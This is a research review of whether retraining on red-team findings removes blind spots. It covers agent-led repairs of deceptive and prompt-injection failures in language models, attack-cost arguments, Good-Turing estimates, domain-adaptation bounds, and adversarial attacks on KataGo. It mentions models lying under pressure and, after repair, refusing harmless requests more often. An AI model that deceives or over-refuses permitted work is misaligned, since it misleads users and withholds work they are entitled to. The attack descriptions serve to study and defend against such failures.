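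The hidden tests were also "unseen" only in a limited sense, because the researchers deliberately chose failures with the same underlying cause as those in the visible tests. For example, they treat lying under pressure and lying on instruction as different problems, and did not expect a repair for one to fix the other. The tests show that repairs worked in new settings, but not that they extended to related kinds of failure.

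Even this result depended on using several tests at once. When agents worked on a single test of prompt injection, their best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that test. On two other tests of the same failure, it closed 2.0% of one gap and widened the other by 11.9%. In a larger experiment on jailbreaks, three teams each worked on one test, and their winning methods had an average effect close to zero on the tests the teams hadn't seen. The agents had fixed only one form of the failure, as Jia and Liang had with distracting sentences.

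Better scores on the visible tests also seemed to stop helping beyond a certain point. The original model in the deception experiment scored 7.5 in the Petri audit. A method from the middle of the agents' ranking lowered this to 5.4 and the top method lowered it to 5.7, a difference within the margin of error. Chen and colleagues checked only four methods for each of two failures, so they could not tell whether the benefit had levelled off.

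### Side effects of the repairs

The researchers tested whether the repaired models could still follow checkable instructions, such as rules about format, in 200 prompts. The score fell for all ten repairs. For five of them it fell by 9.5 to 12 points, so at least 19 to 24 prompts went from right to wrong. These results, reported in the paper, are less favourable than Anthropic's claim, in its summary of the study, that the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities".

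The safeguard against such damage missed it because, with only 200 prompts, it could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. No single drop is conclusive, but all ten changes were drops. If rises and falls were equally likely and the changes were independent, that would happen about once in 1,000 times. The changes aren't fully independent, since some repairs started from the same model, but the pattern still suggests that the repairs caused new failures.

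In a larger experiment, 12 agents spent a week trying to reduce ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once in a model with 32 billion parameters. Of 340 scored attempts, 116 reduced all ten, and only two made any of them significantly worse. Among these ten, reducing one behaviour rarely seemed to worsen another.

Many retrained versions developed a problem that was not on the list: they refused harmless requests measurably more often than the original did. The researchers rejected any version that did this, which accounted for 69 of the 73 rejections. On a scale where 100 would mean complete repair, the best accepted version scored 21.6 and the best rejected one 48.0. Every version that scored between them failed the refusal check. Without that check, the agents could have reported more than twice the improvement with a less useful model.

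Chen and colleagues also tried the approach on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, a Claude Sonnet 5 agent produced a training set of about 2,400 examples that brought the model's audit score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The agent had been improving results on this same audit, so the score is weaker evidence about failures the audit doesn't cover.

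### Raising the cost of attack

Meta expected further red-teaming to make its models more robust, which can benefit a developer even if some failures remain. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Risk Under Pressure* that developers should aim to make attacks too expensive for realistic attackers. On this view, the fourfold drop in failures found per hour in Llama 2 is useful protection even if red-teamers can always find more.

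Additional layers of defense can make attacks even harder. If 1% of attacks get past a model and a separate filter misses 5% of those, one attack in 2,000 succeeds. The benefit is smaller if the attacks that get past the model also tend to get past the filter. Dziemian and colleagues recommend a different kind of layer, which limits what a model can do after reading untrusted text, because training alone had left every model in their contest vulnerable.

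Repeated training doesn't always make a model harder to attack. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested one open model after successive stages of training. One type of automated attack worked on 50% of harmful requests after the first stage, 67% after the second and 90% after the third. The later stages undid much of the earlier protection, but they were not simply further rounds of safety repair.

The researchers also compared another model with a version of it that had received extra safety training. The success rate of one attack fell from 98% to 75%, but that of another rose from 36% to 67%. This looks more like blind spots shifting than being removed, although the attacks were automated and the study doesn't identify which part of the training caused the rise. The cost of an attack also varied by up to about five times between types of harm, so an average can hide a type that is much easier to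 attack. Larger budgets also help attackers. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model resisted 87% of automated attacks at a small budget but only 66% at the largest.

Critics object more fundamentally that developers can repair only what they can recognise. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much safety research involves vague tasks whose answers can't be reliably checked. People and AI systems could then miss the same errors and become confident in a model that isn't safe. Chen and colleagues reply that their tasks had clear tests. But they list unknown and rare failures as a weakness of their approach, because without a test the agents have nothing to improve.

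After cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic said its pre-release checks had not warned it of such severe misalignment. It has since added tests for the behaviour, including a hacking exercise that the model cannot solve within the permitted limits. Anthropic also found that biased reasoning, which contributed to the problem, had become less common across successive released models, but said the most worrying behaviour is still difficult to find before release.

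## What theory predicts about failures not yet found

If developers can't find every failure before release, they can at least ask what the failures they have found imply about the rest. One approach is to sort the known failures into types, such as errors about dates, pronouns or sarcasm, and treat them as a sample. Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked out how to estimate the chance that the next item in a sample will be of a type nobody has seen yet, as part of the effort to break German Enigma ciphers in the Second World War. The Good-Turing estimate is

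s / n

where n is the number of failures collected and s is the number of types that appear exactly once.

For example, if writers had collected 500 failures and 40 types appeared exactly once, the estimated chance that the next failure is of a new type would be 40/500, or 8%. If a failure picked at random from the 500 had arrived last, it would have been the first of its type only if its type appeared once, which is true of 8% of them. The next failure should have about the same chance of being new if it comes from the same source.

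Let pᵢ be the share of failures that belong to type i when these writers attack this model, and let s be the number of types seen exactly once in n failures. After n failures, the expected share belonging to unseen types is Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ, while the expected value of s/n is Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. Each term in the second sum has one fewer factor of 1 − pᵢ, so s/n slightly overestimates the unseen share on average.

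Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, apply the estimate to software bugs that users report before release. They call it a conservative upper bound, but it is conservative only on average. In their simulation of 20 equally common bugs, the estimate after 25 reports averaged 29.3% and the true value averaged 27.7%, but the estimate was at least as high as the true value in only 53% of runs. According to *NOVA* (2026), the error shrinks roughly with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes about four times as many failures.

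The 8% is a share of failures, not of inputs, so if one attempt in ten produces a failure, about 0.8% of attempts should produce a failure of a new type. The estimate doesn't indicate how many types remain or how serious they are, and it depends on how researchers define a type. If they group all date errors together, few types will appear only once, and the estimate will be low. If they treat every wording as a separate type, almost every type will appear only once, and the estimate will approach 100%.

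### How retraining and adaptive writers break the estimate

The calculation assumes that every failure comes from the same mix of types, so it holds only while the same writers attack an unchanged model in the same way. Suppose dates account for 300 of the 500 failures, and retraining removes all date errors and changes nothing else. Of every 100 earlier failures, 40 remain, including the 8 of unseen types. The unseen share therefore rises from 8% to 20%, even though retraining has created no new blind spots. If retraining removed every known type, all the remaining failures would be of unseen types.

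Counting successes per attempt avoids this mistake. If retraining completely fixed every known type of failure, the same writers making the same kinds of attempts should succeed about 0.8% of the time. A much higher rate would mean that some known types had survived, that retraining had caused new failures, or that the writers had changed what they tried.

Writers usually change what they try because they learn from the model's answers. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) studies a similar problem in programs that test software by generating large numbers of inputs. Some of these programs build on inputs that reached new parts of the code, so their chance of finding a particular error rises over time. Standard estimates of the remaining risk are then well below the true risk, and an engineer who trusts them may stop testing far too early.

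An estimate of undiscovered failures based on one group of writers may also not apply to a new group. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) describes a search that draws on several experts and makes a separate estimate for each. An estimate based on the text attacks against hate speech detectors would not have covered the later emoji attack.

### When a repair carries over to other inputs

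A claim that training has removed a blind spot is a claim about inputs nobody has written yet. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) studies when such claims can be justified. The learner in the paper has labelled examples from one distribution but is tested on another, from which it has only unlabelled examples.

"Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation" considers three assumptions about the training and test distributions: their inputs are similar, some available classifier does well on both, and any given input has the same correct label in both. If either of the first two assumptions fails, no learning algorithm is guaranteed to succeed, even if the other two hold.

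The invented example of date errors in the first section shows the difficulty. All the failure examples stated a person's age. The third assumption holds because people label dates by the same rules in any wording, and the second holds if the model can learn date arithmetic at all. But the first fails because other date inputs look different from the examples. A model that has learned to compare dates can give the same answers on every training example as one that has learned only to handle ages.

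Ben-David, Crammer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, asked when good performance on one distribution should lead to good performance on another. The standard answer takes the form of a bound:

error on new inputs ≤ error on trained inputs + d + λ

Here λ is the lowest total error that any single available classifier makes on the two distributions. Any two available classifiers disagree at some rate on the trained inputs and at some rate on the new ones, and d is the largest difference between those two rates across all such pairs.

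In the example, both repaired models make errors on 5% of ages. Their error rates on other date wordings are 5% and 40%, so they disagree on at least 35% of those inputs, and d is at least 35 percentage points. The bound therefore allows an error rate of 40% or more, and the wording-only repair reached 40%. Claiming that training removes a blind spot requires assuming either that d is small or that training will favour the general rule over the narrow one.

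These theorems rule out any guarantee, based on the failure examples alone, that repairs will carry over. Repairs may still carry over, because training often favours general rules, and training on imitations of early attacks helped NLI models against later ones. Researchers can avoid this limit by collecting and labelling other wordings, although they may need a large number. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, by Ben-David and Urner, shows that even under very strong assumptions, the number of examples required grows without limit as the range of possible inputs grows, though most of those examples can be unlabelled.

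### Why robustness can need more data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, calculated how many examples a classifier needs to stay correct when an attacker slightly alters the input. In their main setting, an input is a list of d numbers, each equal to a class average plus random noise, and the attacker can shift every number by up to ε. With a suitable level of noise, one labelled example is enough for 99% accuracy on unaltered inputs, but resisting the attacker takes on the order of ε²√d examples. With too few examples, any learning algorithm will get about half of the attacked inputs wrong.

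A hypothetical case shows where the difference comes from. Each input has 10,000 numbers, which average +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 5. A classifier multiplies each number in a new input by the matching number in a single training example and adds the products. If the input and the example belong to the same class, the total averages 10,000 and typically varies by about 2,500, so it is almost always positive, which is the correct sign.

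But the training example is mostly noise. An attacker who shifts each number by 0.3 in the most harmful direction changes the total by about 12,000, which is usually enough to reverse the answer. If the classifier uses the average of ten training examples, much of the noise cancels out, and the same attack changes the total by only about 4,500.

The result depends on the type of data. Schmidt and colleagues also studied inputs made up only of +1s and −1s, where a classifier that first rounds every number needs no extra examples to withstand attacks. This may explain why robust training reached about 90% accuracy under attack on MNIST, a set of nearly black-and-white handwritten digits. On CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, a model that had fully learned its attacked training images scored 87% on ordinary test images but only 47% under attack.

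People who write failure examples don't shift thousands of numbers by tiny amounts, so we can't use √d to estimate how many examples a language task needs. One part of the proof is closer to human attacks, because the attacker uses only one fixed shift per class and never has to see the model. A new kind of input could therefore expose the same lack of data. Accuracy on ordinary inputs can also level off long before a model has enough examples to handle harder ones.

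Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) proved in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* that, in similar simple settings, adding training data can make adversarially trained models fall further behind ordinary ones on unaltered inputs before they start to catch up.

### When training on attacks lowers robustness

Adversarial training with few examples can make a model worse against the attack it was trained on. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022), in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*, proved this for a linear classifier on data where one number in each input determines the label and the others are noise. The attacker weakens the useful number by moving it towards the boundary between the classes.

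Adversarial training has the same effect here as weakening that number in every training example. When there are fewer examples than numbers per input, the classifier can also tell the examples apart by their noise, and it relies on noise more as the useful number gets weaker. Its error rate under attack is

Φ(−(r/2 − ε) / φ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, r is the distance between the classes and ε is the size of the attack used in training. The quantity φ grows with the noise, the strength of the attack at test time, and the ratio of numbers per input to training examples.

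With 1,000 numbers per input, 50 examples, r = 12, noise with a standard deviation of 1 and a test attack of size 4.5, φ is about 3. Ordinary training (ε = 0) then gives an error rate of about 2% under attack, and training against the full attack raises it to about 31%.

Clarysse and colleagues found the same pattern on CIFAR10 when the attack covered a small square of each photograph. Adversarial training did worse than ordinary training on small subsets of the data but better on large ones.

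Human-written attacks often weaken useful evidence too. A writer might replace a slur with an allusion, or avoid the words that link a question to its answer. A model trained on a few such examples could learn to rely on the writers' habits instead of that evidence, which fits the hypothesis-only results for Adversarial NLI. But the theorem assumes that every training example is attacked, and most human projects mix failure examples with ordinary data. Language models also start with far more knowledge than this linear classifier. The result is best read as an explanation of how new failures could arise, not as an estimate of how common they are.

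### Why repeated rounds can stall

*A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022) models the cycle of attack and retraining. In each round, developers train a model with an error rate of at most ε on the current data. Ideal writers then find a representative sample of all its errors, and the developers add these to the data.

If ε were zero, no two models would share an error, so a majority vote of the first three would always be right. If ε is positive and the starting data resembles the inputs of interest, the vote's error rate is on the order of ε² (0.25% when ε is 5%). On some tasks, however, further rounds aren't guaranteed to help, because later models can forget what earlier ones learned. If some labels are wrong or disputed, the collected errors also increasingly concentrate on those inputs.

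This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't conflict with the success rate that kept falling over 20 rounds in the ten-passage study. It shows that adding rounds doesn't guarantee that blind spots are removed, even with writers who find every kind of error. In *CHASE* (2026), three cycles against a machine attacker made a language model more resistant to held-out attacks, but there too each cycle helped less than the one before.

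### Go programs under fresh attack

The board game Go is a demanding test of whether training on known attacks removes a weakness. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, plays far better than any person, but an earlier project trained a machine adversary that beat a 2022 version in 97% of games. The adversary gets KataGo to form a ring of stones that it wrongly evaluates as safe until it is too late to save the ring. Amateurs can learn to avoid this trap, so KataGo's vulnerability to it fits the definition of a blind spot.

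Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. The first, which KataGo's developer had already added, was training on games that started from known ring positions. The second was nine rounds in which an adversary and KataGo trained against each other in turn. The third was a Go program with a different type of neural network. The researchers then trained new adversaries against each program. In the table, search is the number of steps the program looks through before each move, and 64 is enough for superhuman play.

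| Program | Search | New attack | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | Ring | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | "Gift" of two stones | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | Larger ring | 56% |
| After nine rounds | 65,536 | Ring, continuing the rounds | 42% |
| After nine rounds | 512 | Ring, trained separately | 81% |
| After nine rounds | 4,096 | Ring, trained separately | 4% |
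| Different network | 65,536 | Ring | 78% |

The training worked well against known attacks. In the nine-round experiment, each new version of KataGo quickly learned to beat the latest adversary in more than 95% of games when given enough search, and it also beat all the earlier adversaries. It didn't show the forgetting that Shirali and colleagues warned about, probably because the training data still included games from every round.

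Most of the successful new attacks used the same trap with a ring of a different size or shape, or with different stones inside it. People find these variants about equally easy to defend against. KataGo had apparently learned to handle particular rings without learning the general rule, much like the wording-only repair in the date example. In a Good-Turing estimate, these attacks would count as familiar if researchers grouped all rings as one type, but many would count as new if they made each shape its own type.

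Later adversaries also generally beat earlier versions of KataGo, so most of the weaknesses they found probably existed before the later training and count as uncovered failures. The gift attack exploits a different kind of failure, in which KataGo needlessly lets the opponent capture two stones. Nobody had found this failure before, but training didn't necessarily cause it.

Machines found all the attacks in the table. They could query KataGo's network freely and train on huge numbers of games, so the win rates don't show how often people would succeed. A human expert later reproduced several of the attacks, and online players had found other ring positions on their own. The defences also made attacks take more compute, and a separately trained adversary hardly ever beat the nine-round program when that program searched more deeply.

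Tseng and colleagues still think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might fully protect a Go program, since defending against any fixed attack takes little computing. The difficulty is finding attacks that are varied enough. In their nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computing as training the defence.

*Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested a neural network that corrects errors in quantum computers against a machine attacker. Adversarial training cut that attacker's success rate from 91.2% to 16.2%, and successful attacks on the main weak point fell by 96%. A newly trained attacker then concentrated on another point that had not been a target before. Accuracy on ordinary inputs fell from about 96% to 94.5%, so the training may also have introduced some new failures.

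### Whether better models make the list unnecessary

Much of this theory treats each family of inputs as a separate problem, but several families may share a cause, such as poor reading or weak arithmetic. A better model could then handle all of them without anyone listing the failures. RoBERTa, for example, correctly answered most of the questions that had fooled BiDAF. *Safetywashing* (2024) reports correlations of 74.5% and 81.5% between models' scores on Adversarial NLI and their general capabilities.

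Theory offers some support for this view. Broad training leaves fewer inputs that are unlike anything in the training data, which makes the similarity assumption of Ben David and colleagues more plausible. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) showed that unlabelled data can supply much of the extra data that robustness requires, because a model can be trained to answer consistently when inputs are altered, even without the correct answers. The experiments used images, but language models train on enormous amounts of unlabelled text.

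The correlations with Adversarial NLI are weaker evidence than they seem because, as Bowman and Dahl argue, a test built from older models' mistakes can miss mistakes that a newer model makes. In the 2026 prompt injection contest, where people attacked current models directly, models' general ability was only weakly related to their resistance to these attacks.

KataGo is the clearest example of general improvement leaving a specific failure in place. It generally played far beyond human level, yet it kept losing to variants of a trap that amateurs can avoid. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is self-play training, in which the program only faces an opponent with its own strengths and misjudgements, so it can get better at ordinary Go without encountering the trap. General improvement is more likely to help with failures caused by a lack of skill than with failures on inputs that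 a capable model has rarely had to handle.
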